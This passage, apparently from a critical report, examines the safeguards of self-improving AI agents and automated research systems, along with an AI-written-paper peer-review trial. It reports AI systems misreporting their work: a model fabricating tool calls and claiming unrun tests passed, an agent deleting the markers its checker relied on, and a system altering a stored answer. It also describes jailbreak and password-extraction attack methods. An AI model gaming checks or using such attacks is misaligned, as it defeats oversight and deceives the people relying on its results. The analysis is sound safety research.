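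The second step made cheating possible because the prompt for proposing improvements, which *Hyperagents* reprints, included the benchmark's hidden tests. The prompt also included an instruction not to tailor improvements to particular problems. But the best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so a good part of the gain was genuine.

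Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated sandboxes with limited network access and a time limit on each execution. They restricted the search to improving scores on coding benchmarks and did not deploy the resulting agents. They also kept each agent's ancestry and code changes so they could trace and undo modifications. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

### An agent that defeated its own test

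Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a safety problem. When the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked from a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

The team evaluated agents on only three programming tasks because it assumed that an agent that fabricates tool use in one task will probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could earn one point for not fabricating tool use and another for using tools throughout. The system marked genuine tool use in its logs. To detect fabrication, a checker hidden from the agents looked for copies of those marks in the model's own text.

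In 150 iterations, the search produced two promising agents. Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points out of 2, and its lineage had found legitimate ways to detect and remove fabricated tool use. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the checker relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect the tool use that the model still fabricated.

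Hiding the checker from agents reduced such gaming but didn't eliminate it, because the checker depended on logs that the agent's own code produced. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes keeping the grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, which would probably have stopped this trick.

The record of code changes let the team find the edit that had raised the score. But people are more likely to inspect a perfect score, so a similar edit by an agent with a mediocre score might have gone unnoticed.

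If nobody notices a cheat, the search will breed from it. *Hyperagents* gives a selection formula similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working offspring gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\bar\alpha)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the three highest scores. Suppose that a cheat scores 1.0, its two best rivals score 0.5, and none of them has offspring. The search is then about six times as likely to pick the cheat as either rival. The cheat loses this advantage only after it has had about five working offspring, many of which will have inherited the trick.

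Other searches that build archives have had the same problem. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates varied programming puzzles. One language model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and a second model labeled the puzzles according to those claims. The archive looked diverse but was full of irrelevant code. Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers, found prompts that caused its evaluator to misclassify safe answers as unsafe. Its developers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to mislead. In all three cases the scoring failed, and better containment of the agents would not have helped.

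### What the agents were allowed to change

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of what agents could modify. The limit is "the agent's own Python codebase" in the safety discussion, but the ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run and score the tests. The difference matters because an agent that can edit its own scoring program can get a perfect score without improving.

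The narrower description is probably right. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that they kept agents from editing the archive and parent selection, and that they hid the checker in the hallucination experiment. The ethics statement may just be loosely worded, but a reader would have to check the released code to be sure, and a safety statement should be especially clear on this point.

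The paper's abstract lists human oversight among the precautions, while an appendix states that the system evaluates changes "without any human intervention". Both can be true if people watched the runs but didn't approve each change. In the safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they actively monitored performance and code changes, but they didn't say how often they checked or what would have made them stop a run.

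### "Never unsafe"

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were "confident the work we have done was never unsafe", but that scaled-up versions could be. Their claim about the completed work seems plausible because the model was weak by current standards, the tasks were ordinary programming problems, and the agents ran in a sandbox.

However, the evidence is weaker than the word "never" suggests. Suppose someone examined all 80 agents from the main run, was certain to recognise any harmful one, and found none. The true rate of harmful agents could still be up to 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the examiner would have recognised only half of the harmful agents, the limit rises to about 7.4%. These figures treat the agents as independent, which related agents are not. A published attempt to break out of the sandbox would be better evidence than a record without incidents, because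 a sandbox can keep an experiment safe even if some agents misbehave.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the system's safety partly to measures such as sandboxing and partly to "the current limitations of frontier FMs" (foundation models). In the same paper, they described agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new foundation models as an exciting future direction. They therefore hope to remove limitations that they credited with helping to keep the system safe.

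The researchers put off retraining partly because of cost, which was also why they kept the selection process fixed. A laboratory with more money could do the retraining and let the selection process change.

Retraining would also make the record of changes much less useful. A person can read an edit to a Python file and reverse it. Retraining changes huge numbers of model weights, and although a team can restore an older copy, nobody can read the changed weights to find out what the new model has learned.

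This doesn't make the paper inconsistent, since it acknowledges that larger versions could be unsafe. But it doesn't set a test that the system must pass before anyone lets it retrain itself. The closest it comes is to suggest exploring a part of the system that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Hyperagents

The most important successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine so far is the system in *Hyperagents*. Its agents can also rewrite the step that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the earlier system. Their initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

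The system improved at tasks other than programming. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept papers rose from 0 to 0.710. It started at zero only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. Its score for designing robot rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The agents also added records of their performance and a memory of what had worked.

In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues counted the restriction to coding benchmarks as a limit on risk. A result in *Hyperagents* casts doubt on that safeguard. The team used agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to write graders for mathematics answers. After 50 iterations, the best grader typically scored 0.630, while the original agent typically made no progress in the same number of iterations. Restricting the tasks evidently doesn't keep an agent from becoming better at improving agents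 for other tasks.

The team ran the agents in containers with limits on time, memory and computation, and without general internet access. According to the command tool's instructions, agents could still install common software packages from a mirror, so the containers weren't completely sealed. Agents couldn't edit the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments they couldn't edit parent selection either. The team logged every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, and released the logs. It acknowledged that hiding the final test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the training tasks.

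This account is clearer than the earlier paper's, and it gives safety as a reason for keeping the evaluator fixed. But the team wants later versions to modify the selection and evaluation steps, then their execution environment and eventually their hardware. It has already run preliminary experiments in which agents changed parent selection. The team also expects that its safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable.

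### Comparing the safeguards

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that runs each experiment in a container with 8 GB of memory and no administrator rights, then deletes the container. The default time limit is five to ten minutes. The system can use the network to install software and download data, but a firewall cuts off access before the experiment starts. The system also scans code for forbidden commands, including the one the AI Scientist used to relaunch itself. An agent could probably get around such a list, because there are many ways to start a program, but the other limits would still apply.

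*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits the code around its own model. The scoring programs, hidden tests and passwords are never present in the agent's container. If a self-modification produces a suspiciously large gain, the system sets it aside for review instead of activating it. This rule could have caught agent 114, which reached a perfect score in two steps.

| System | Isolation | What agents could not edit | What an outsider can check |
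|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | Minimal | Little, by the developers' account | The advice to users |
| Meta agent of Hu and colleagues | Reportedly isolated | The meta agent | The released code, but not the manual inspection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandbox, limited network, time limits | Archive and parent selection; unclear for scoring | Code and record of changes, but not the monitoring |
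| *Hyperagents* | Containers, no general internet access | Evaluator, tasks, underlying model | Code and full logs |
| *AutoResearchClaw* | Container, no network during experiments | Shared datasets | Stated limits on memory, time and network |
| *Infinity Machine* | New container each time, network off by default | Scoring, hidden tests, core program | The stated rules for grading and review |

Most of the technical limits at least partly pass the report's third test, because they specify what happens and when, and someone with the code can confirm it. "Human oversight" and "active monitoring" fail because they could mean anything from reading every change to checking a graph once a day. The large-gain rule in *Infinity Machine* is better because it identifies the event that triggers a review. But when that system runs autonomously, automated checks, including an adversarial audit and an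 independent re-check of the final result, replace the human reviewer.

### What self-reported incidents miss

A published incident is good evidence that a failure can happen. Researchers have little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, and for the AI Scientist and agent 114 they published the code edits. Published incidents are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen. The AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers in about a week, and its developers described the problems as happening "in one run", "in some cases" or "occasionally", which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

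*Infinity Machine* reports no observed attempts to read hidden tests or escape, but its developers had not searched the logs systematically, so the paper calls this "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate". *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) does report a rate. Regular audits of a language model's behaviour during training found confirmed cheating in less than 2% of the model's attempts. This figure includes only the cheating that the audits caught, so if they missed half of it, the true share could be close to 4%.

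Many incidents also go unpublished. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 were newly documented. One anecdote describes a more serious breach than anything the AI Scientist did. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told them that the system had once found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the task easier.

The absence of incidents with a weak model is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in the video game NetHack. It succeeded 40% of the time, by eating a monster that causes hallucinations and waiting until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick in the same game, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it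 explored more effectively. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, both far behind the models of late 2026, so agents built on newer models might behave quite differently in the same sandbox.

In all of these reports, the developers decided what counted as an incident, and they may have missed some. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered less than half of the code that handles language models. An independent group could search the logs from *Hyperagents* for failures that the team overlooked, and count them. For the first AI Scientist, outsiders have mainly the developers' two accounts, which differ on how well they had contained it.

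## The trial of AI-written papers in peer review

In 2025, the AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, where volunteer reviewers judged them alongside papers by humans. The trial was too small to show much about how well the system does research. It is more useful as a test of safeguards, because the team named several harms, promised measures against them and carried out those measures.

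### What everyone agreed to

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, focuses on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. According to Yamada and colleagues, ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers gave permission, and a research ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. Reviewers knew a few submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated. The team decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever their scores, because it didn't want to set a precedent before scientists agreed on standards for such work.

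Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped to build the system, described the arrangements in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The team and the organisers agreed to limit the AI-written papers to three of the 43 submissions, to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and to keep those three off the conference's public review site.

These arrangements are more concrete than most of the safeguards in the advocates' other texts. They specify who does what and when, the organisers could confirm each step, and the team did withdraw the papers.

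### How the team picked three papers

The system wrote each paper without human edits, but people decided which attempts to keep. Yamada and colleagues report that the system generated 161 ideas and that the team chose the three papers from 37 finished drafts. The paper that did best was one of 24 drafts. Team members checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and tested the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. For the one applied paper, they also chose the real-world datasets.

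The team argues that this filtering didn't improve any paper. Without it, the system would have produced the same three papers along with many worse ones, at a greater total cost. That's a fair point about what the system can write, but who does the filtering matters a great deal to reviewers. If the team had submitted all 37 drafts, the workshop would have had 77 papers to review instead of 43. An author who cared less about reviewers' time could leave the filtering to them.

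### The scores

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the others' scores as 3, 7 and 4 for a paper on detecting crop pests, and 3, 3 and 3 for one on mislabelled data.

The best paper tested a way of training networks to recombine familiar parts into new expressions. The method didn't help, a result that fit the workshop's focus on negative results. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a confidence rating meaning they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

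The team later found a serious fault in the paper's code. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so a network could get many answers right by memorising them. This could have hidden a real benefit of the method, which was supposed to help with unfamiliar expressions. The workshop's reviewers didn't raise the overlap as a weakness, according to the team's summary of their comments. Reviewers who mostly judge a paper's text can easily miss an error like this, whoever wrote the code.

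The promise to withdraw also made the result less certain. Because the papers were going to be withdrawn, the organisers skipped the meta-review, in which they could have overruled the scores. Sakana AI acknowledged in March 2025 that the organisers might in theory have rejected the best paper. A month later, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) said that it would have been accepted if a human had written it. The 2026 account in *Nature* is more careful, reporting that the organisers thought acceptance very likely. So "passed peer review" here means that one paper scored above the usual threshold.

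The workshop's threshold for acceptance was also fairly low, with about 70% of submissions accepted, compared with 32% at ICLR's main conference. The team reviewed all three papers itself and concluded that none met the main conference's standard.

### How little one success in three shows

Suppose that each paper the team selects has the same chance $p$ of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The usual 95% interval leaves out values of $p$ that would make a result this good, or this bad, very unlikely. The lower limit is the value at which at least one success in three has a probability of only 2.5%:

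$$1-(1-p)^3=0.025,\qquad p\approx 0.008.$$

The upper limit is the value at which at most one success has that probability:

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2=0.025,\qquad p\approx 0.906.$$

The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The trial can't distinguish a system that succeeds only 10% of the time from authors with the workshop's ordinary acceptance rate of 70%. Such a system would get at least one paper accepted in 27% of such trials, and authors with the ordinary rate would do no better than the AI Scientist in 22% of them.

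In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider makes the same point, saying that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

Even this wide interval applies only to papers that people selected as the best. For the concern about overloaded reviewers, the success rate of unselected papers matters more, and the trial didn't measure it. But one success shows that an AI-written paper can get through. The same article gives Clune's estimate that a paper took up to 15 hours and cost around $140. At that price, even a low success rate might be enough for someone who only wants more publications.

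### An independent evaluation

The developers chose the papers and wrote up the trial themselves, so an outside test is useful. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the 2024 version of the system for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

Researchers gave the AI system two ideas, and it generated ten more. It classified all 12 as novel, although several were established techniques and neither of the supplied ideas was new. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One manuscript claimed a gain in energy efficiency because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, even though the program used more memory. Another still contained the placeholder "Conclusions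 Here".

Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. But they were impressed that each manuscript cost only about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work. They thought a reviewer or instructor who only skimmed one might not realise that a machine had written it. This makes the concern about overloaded reviewers more plausible, because papers that look respectable take longer to reject.

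Their test was limited to one research area, one small dataset and one language model, GPT-4o, and an undergraduate did the coding. It also provides little evidence about the later system in the ICLR trial, which writes its own starting code and uses newer models.

Beel and colleagues recommended that venues not accept entirely AI-generated manuscripts for now, and that they revisit this position regularly. They also proposed that researchers who submit AI-generated work publish full logs, including prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. Editors can enforce this by refusing papers that arrive without logs. Outsiders could then check the numbers and see how many failed attempts preceded the submitted one, although someone could still delete unfavorable runs before sharing the logs.

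### Matching the harms to the safeguards

Yamada and colleagues warned that automated papers could harm science by overwhelming peer review, adding noise to the literature, inflating researchers' credentials and reusing other people's ideas without credit. The table shows what the team did about each harm and who could enforce a similar measure elsewhere.

| Harm | Safeguard in the trial | Who could enforce it elsewhere |
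|---|---|---|
| Overloaded reviewers | Organisers' consent, a limit of three papers, an opt-out for reviewers | Conferences and journals, by limiting submissions |
| Noise in the literature | Withdrawal before publication | Conferences and journals, if they know which papers to remove |
| Inflated credentials | Disclosure to organisers, labels on AI papers | Publishers and employers, if authors are honest or detection works |
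| Uncredited ideas | Automated literature search | Reviewers who happen to know the earlier work |

Consent, the limit on papers and withdrawal were concrete safeguards, but they applied only to three papers that a cooperative team submitted to one workshop. The system's code is public, its licence lets anyone use and change it, and other users have not promised to follow the same safeguards. Clune told Scientific American that in the very short term there will be "a lot of slop and garbage", and that peer-review systems will have to deal with it. He may be right that much better research will follow, but in the meantime volunteer reviewers will do most of the work of screening out bad papers.

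Labels on AI-generated papers help only if people choose to use them. Sakana AI says it watermarks all of its AI-generated papers and recommends that others do the same. Labels also conflict with blind evaluation, because the workshop's reviewers could have used visible ones to identify the AI-generated papers and treat them differently. Sakana AI acknowledges this difficulty and suggests it may be fairer to judge the science before revealing who or what produced it.

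The safeguard against uncredited ideas is the weakest. Yamada and colleagues concede that, despite its literature search, the system can still reinvent existing ideas without detecting the overlap. When Beel and colleagues tested the 2024 version, its search didn't reject any ideas.

#### Could an automated reviewer hold back the flood?

Yamada and colleagues also suggest that automated reviewers could eventually filter out flawed papers before people spend time on them. Their own automated reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 69%, the average of its success rates on papers that human reviewers accepted and papers they rejected. The equivalent figure for people is 66%, from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees unknowingly judged the same papers.

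The similar totals hide very different mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that human reviewers had rejected. In the human experiment, the second committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. As a filter against weak papers, the automated reviewer would let nearly half of them through. If an author submitted three weak papers and the filter judged each one independently, the chance that at least one got past it would be

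$$1-0.55^3\approx 0.83.$$

Developers can make the filter stricter. When the team told a simpler version to reject papers if in doubt, it accepted only 18% of the papers that people had rejected, but it also rejected 41% of those that people had accepted. The choice of language model matters even more. With GPT-4o, the reviewer rejected 88% of the papers that people had accepted. Similarly, in the independent evaluation, which used the same model, the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, and human reviewers had rejected the one it accepted.

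An automated reviewer could still help authors find problems in their papers. But anyone who can run the same reviewer can generate drafts until one passes, so relying on it to screen submissions would be risky.

### The companies accused of not asking

Two other companies, the Autoscience Institute (with a system called Carl) and Intology (with one called Zochi), announced AI-generated papers at ICLR 2025 workshops at about the same time. Academics complained publicly that the companies had used volunteer reviewers as free testers without their consent. Reviewers give their time to help other researchers and improve the literature, and may not want to spend it evaluating a company's product.

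Autoscience mostly emphasised the value of the research in its public statements. AI News (2025) quotes the company as saying that "legitimate results should be added to the public knowledge base", wherever they come from. Autoscience also said that AI-generated work needs clear attribution so that readers can distinguish it from human work. It withdrew Carl's papers from the workshops while organisers worked out their rules, and planned to propose a separate workshop for research by autonomous systems.

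The complaint was about how the company had used reviewers' time, and withdrawing a paper after the reviews doesn't give that time back. The company has a point that a correct result is no less correct because a machine found it, but that doesn't address this complaint. A separate workshop would be better, because its reviewers would know they had volunteered to review AI-written papers.

Intology then submitted a paper to a more prestigious venue, the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Zochi publishes a paper*, the company's announcement, describes human involvement as "typically limited to figure creation, citation formatting, and minor fixes". According to Scientific American, people also verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. These accounts explain who did the research, but not whether the reviewers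 should have been consulted.

Yamada and colleagues argue that Carl and Zochi needed more human help than their own system, the AI Scientist. They also say that Carl's papers appeared in a track with lower standards, and that reviewers on average recommended rejecting each one. In an April 2025 *Research & Development World* article about Autoscience, Buntz reports that workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions. The 95% interval for that success rate is 19% to 99%. It overlaps heavily with the interval for the AI Scientist, so the acceptances don't show which system is better.

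Asking permission made the AI Scientist's trial slower and smaller. The companies that apparently didn't ask got similar publicity, at least at first. Without a rule that applies to everyone, teams that ask permission are at a disadvantage.

### What conferences and publishers require

When the trial took place, most rules treated AI as a writing aid. Buntz (2025) lists several in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*. For example, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited AI in grant proposal review, and the American Society for Microbiology's journals banned AI images and required authors to disclose AI use. Beel and colleagues noted that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, let authors generate text, tables and code with AI. Its rules did not yet address AI that conducts the research itself.

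ICLR has since become stricter. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, and that authors who use AI must state how they used it. ICLR only recommends that workshops, like the one where the trial took place, follow this policy.

Other venues regulate particular uses. In its *CEUR WS Policy on AI Assisting Tools* (2026), the workshop proceedings publisher CEUR-WS allows AI-generated images only in papers whose core topic is automatic image generation. It also warns authors against rephrasing text with AI without human oversight.

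The trial's safeguards have therefore had mixed success as rules:

- Disclosure is now a requirement at ICLR's main conference.
- A ban on purely AI-written papers there has taken the place of case-by-case consent and withdrawal.
- Watermarking is still a recommendation from the company that does it.
- Automated review has met resistance. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers in 2026 work under one of two policies. One prohibits language models altogether, and the other allows them only for understanding papers and related work and for polishing reviews.

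It's unclear how much the trial contributed to this. ICLR 2026 received nearly 20,000 submissions and had its own urgent problems with AI-generated text, so it would probably have tightened its rules anyway.

### Compliance and detection

Retraction Watch (2026) links to an article reporting that only 0.1% of papers disclose the use of AI, possibly because authors fear stigma. Nobody knows the true share of papers with AI-written text, but it must be far higher. Retraction Watch says in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) that tips about papers with fake references "skyrocketed" in 2025. A fake reference doesn't prove that AI did the research, but it is the kind of noise in the literature that Yamada and colleagues worried about.

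Reviewers have also broken the rules. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes how Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of some reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission and asked for help on social media. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, then examined the conference's reviews. Ben's Bites' *Pangram Labs* reports that the company found about 21% of the 75,800 reviews to be fully AI-generated and signs of AI use in more than half. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* reports that some authors withdrew their submissions. ICLR (2025) responded that it would act on the concerns over the following two weeks.

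Yamada and colleagues warned that widespread use of their automated reviewer could lower the quality of reviews. But while their trial protected reviewers from AI-generated papers, it did not give authors equivalent protection from AI-generated reviews.

ICML has gone furthest in enforcing its rules. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI that they had explicitly accepted. (One version of the post gives the number of reviewers as 398, another as 506.) This safeguard carries a real penalty, since reviewers could lose their own submissions, but it applies to dishonest reviewing and not to papers written by an AI system.

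Enforcing a ban on AI-written papers is harder. Sui admits that conferences and journals usually lack reliable ways to detect them, and another study that Retraction Watch links to found that human judgment alone isn't enough to identify AI-assisted academic text. Software can help, but even a good detector makes many false accusations when few papers break the rule. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 of 20,000 submissions are entirely AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 AI papers and 190 human ones, so about one accusation in six would be false. People would need to check each flagged paper before a conference rejected it, which would take up more of the time the rule was supposed to save.

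## Whether the proposed safety research was carried out

The researchers who ran the peer-review trial kept their promises, which covered three papers at one workshop. It is harder to check whether the research that Clune and his colleagues called for in 2019 and 2020 was done, because they asked a whole field to do it and set no deadline. Advocates have since done a fair amount of safety work, but most of it uses open-ended methods to test ordinary language models, whereas the 2020 agenda was about controlling open-ended search.

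This section compares the proposals in the two agendas with the tools that Clune cites as follow-through, an outside project on safe agent design, the self-improving systems that advocates have built, and a critique by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026). It doesn't follow up every paper that cites the agendas, so somebody else may have carried out a proposal that none of these matches. Automatic tracing wouldn't settle the question either, because it makes mistakes, especially with vague statements, and Clune's requests in 2019 were vague. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026), which uses automatic tracing on language research, reports only broad patterns because of these mistakes.

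### Searches that find weaknesses

In his 2026 essay, Clune cites three tools that he and others at Recursive worked on earlier in their careers: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. The main version of each keeps an archive of its findings and prompts a language model to generate something new.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, searched for prompts that get a chatbot to give unsafe answers. (Clune isn't an author, but Rocktäschel is.) Their archive is a grid, with ten kinds of risk along one side, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack along the other, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Each step of the search works like this:

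1. The program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. The program drops the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target chatbot answers the new prompt.
4. Another model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the less safe answer gets the cell.

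After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked on two Llama models, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

The team also used the prompts to make a model safer. It ran 15 searches against a Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with almost no loss in general ability. But when the team ran the search again on the retrained model, the rate rose to 39%. The 39% figure is more relevant to attackers who adapt. It is also the best evidence that tools of this kind are useful, because a fixed set of test prompts would have missed nearly all of the remaining weakness.

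In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) looked for surprising abilities as well as failures. One model, the "scientist", writes test tasks in code, with instructions and a scoring method, and another model, the "subject", attempts them. The scientist adjusts the difficulty and discards tasks that resemble old ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

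Human raters found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores mostly agreed with the raters' scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but they were slightly too high overall and less reliable on very difficult tasks. That lower reliability matters for safety testing because the abilities that worry people most may be the hardest to score.

The results also depended on which model wrote the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for GPT-4o, it found 2,873 new tasks, including many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed. About a fifth of GPT-4o's own proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to "augment, not replace" other safety tests, which seems right.

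Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had a language model write programs for two opponents and improve each one against the other. They used two games, a simple chase and a safety game called Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of GPT-4o mini at seven levels of increasingly strong defence. The best version of the search won at least 70% of its games at each of the first six levels, but none at the seventh, which combines several filters. A baseline that wrote new attacks without using the results of earlier ones won 15% at levels three and four and none at higher levels. One successful attack asked for the password as a list of numbers, one per letter, and then converted them back into letters, which got past a filter that looked for the password itself.

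The team then let the language model write defences. Within ten rounds, the new defences stopped all 18 of the strong attackers chosen for the test, while still answering harmless questions. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close loopholes as soon as it found them. But the attackers in this test were fixed. The retrained Llama model also looked nearly perfect against old attacks, then failed when a new search started, so I expect at least some of these defences to fail in the same way.

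### Ordinary models as the target

Clune is right that these tools can make AI safer. They find weaknesses that people might miss, and Rainbow Teaming helped to fix some of them. But in the experiments above, each search for weaknesses targeted a finished language model that did not change during the search. None of the tools tested an agent that was rewriting itself, or limited what an open-ended search could produce. The experiments used open-ended methods to make ordinary models safer, which is different from the research proposed in the 2020 agenda.

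The tools also help indirectly, because most current self-improving agents run on ordinary language models. A team could also use the tools on every agent that its search produces. A well-funded laboratory could afford to generate 1,000 test tasks for each of the 80 agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run and to run the agents on them. At 10 cents a task, generating the tasks would cost about $8,000. Running the agents would be an additional cost, and they use much more computation than a language model needs to give a single answer.

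But the tester would have to be one the agents couldn't tamper with. Otherwise, one of them might defeat it, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on fabricated tool use.

### Safety inside the search

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), an outside group, have gone further in making safety part of what a search rewards. Their paper, *MaMa*, notes that safeguards are "largely absent" from programs that design agents automatically, such as the one by Hu and colleagues. Their program designs teams of agents that should stay safe even if one member turns hostile.

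A "Meta-Agent" proposes a team, which means its members, their tools and who can talk to whom. A "Meta-Adversary" then tries 25 attacks on it. Each attack overwrites one member's instructions with malicious ones, and the five most damaging attacks go back to the Meta-Agent, which revises the design. In effect, the program looks for the team $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(a)+\eta\,s(a^{*})\right],$$

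where $q(a)$ is the quality of the team's work in normal conditions, $a^{*}$ is the same team under the most damaging attack, $s(a^{*})$ is how safely it then behaves, and $\eta$ sets how much safety counts.

Language-model judges rated safety and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The initial teams already used two common defences, filtering tools and limiting each agent to the ones it needed. A single hostile agent still lowered the safety score from 4.89 to 1.66 for travel planning and from 4.31 to 1.53 for a personal assistant. The redesigned teams scored 3.81 and 3.75 under attack, with little or no loss of quality. Many of them required one agent to request any action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Most withstood three hostile agents, but safety fell steeply when there were more.

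Nöther and colleagues also say that designing teams against more hostile agents makes them safer, with some loss of quality. Their figures clearly show the loss of quality but not the gain in safety. Averaged over four kinds of work, quality falls from 3.73 with one hostile agent during design to 2.85 with three. Safety is 4.18 with one, 4.25 with two and 4.05 with three. If each team was tested against as many attackers as it was designed for, teams designed against more attackers faced harder tests, which could obscure an improvement in safety, but the table isn't enough to confirm this.

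MaMa is safety research on automated design of the kind that Clune asked for in 2019, and its code is public. It is a directed search, and it can reward safety because its designers can describe what a safe team does in a particular job and have a judge score it. That is much harder in a search with no stated outcome. MaMa also addresses only the danger that a team member fails or turns hostile, and it assumes that the program designing the team can be trusted.

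### The two agendas, item by item

There are signs that people acted on each of Clune's 2019 requests, though the requests were too loose for anyone to say they had been met. He asked for investment, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for Automated Capability Discovery. He asked for contact with safety researchers, and Clune says he has advised AI safety non-profits and given invited input to American, European and Canadian officials. He also asked AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves, and he has co-written several safety papers.

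The proposals that Ecoffet and colleagues made in 2020 are easier to compare with later work, because they described particular experiments.

| Proposal in 2020 | Closest later work | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a search partway through and see how far the copies diverge | Lu and colleagues repeated whole searches and got consistent sets of tasks | In part; they compared test tasks, not evolved agents |
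| Train a controller to choose what the search rewards | None of these works | No match |
| Vary the conditions to find reliable ways to steer the search | *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* varies selection rules; Nöther and colleagues vary the number of attackers | In part |
| Use models of human preferences to guide selection | *OMNI* uses a model of what people find interesting | In part; it guides the search towards interest, not safety |
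| Find good results without ever trying a forbidden one | None of these works | No match |
| Train in one simulator and test in a more accurate one | Nöther and colleagues tested their teams with other models and other attacks | Loosely; the logic is similar |
| Analyse new network architectures automatically | Lu and colleagues automate tests of what a model does | No match; the proposal was about how a network works inside |

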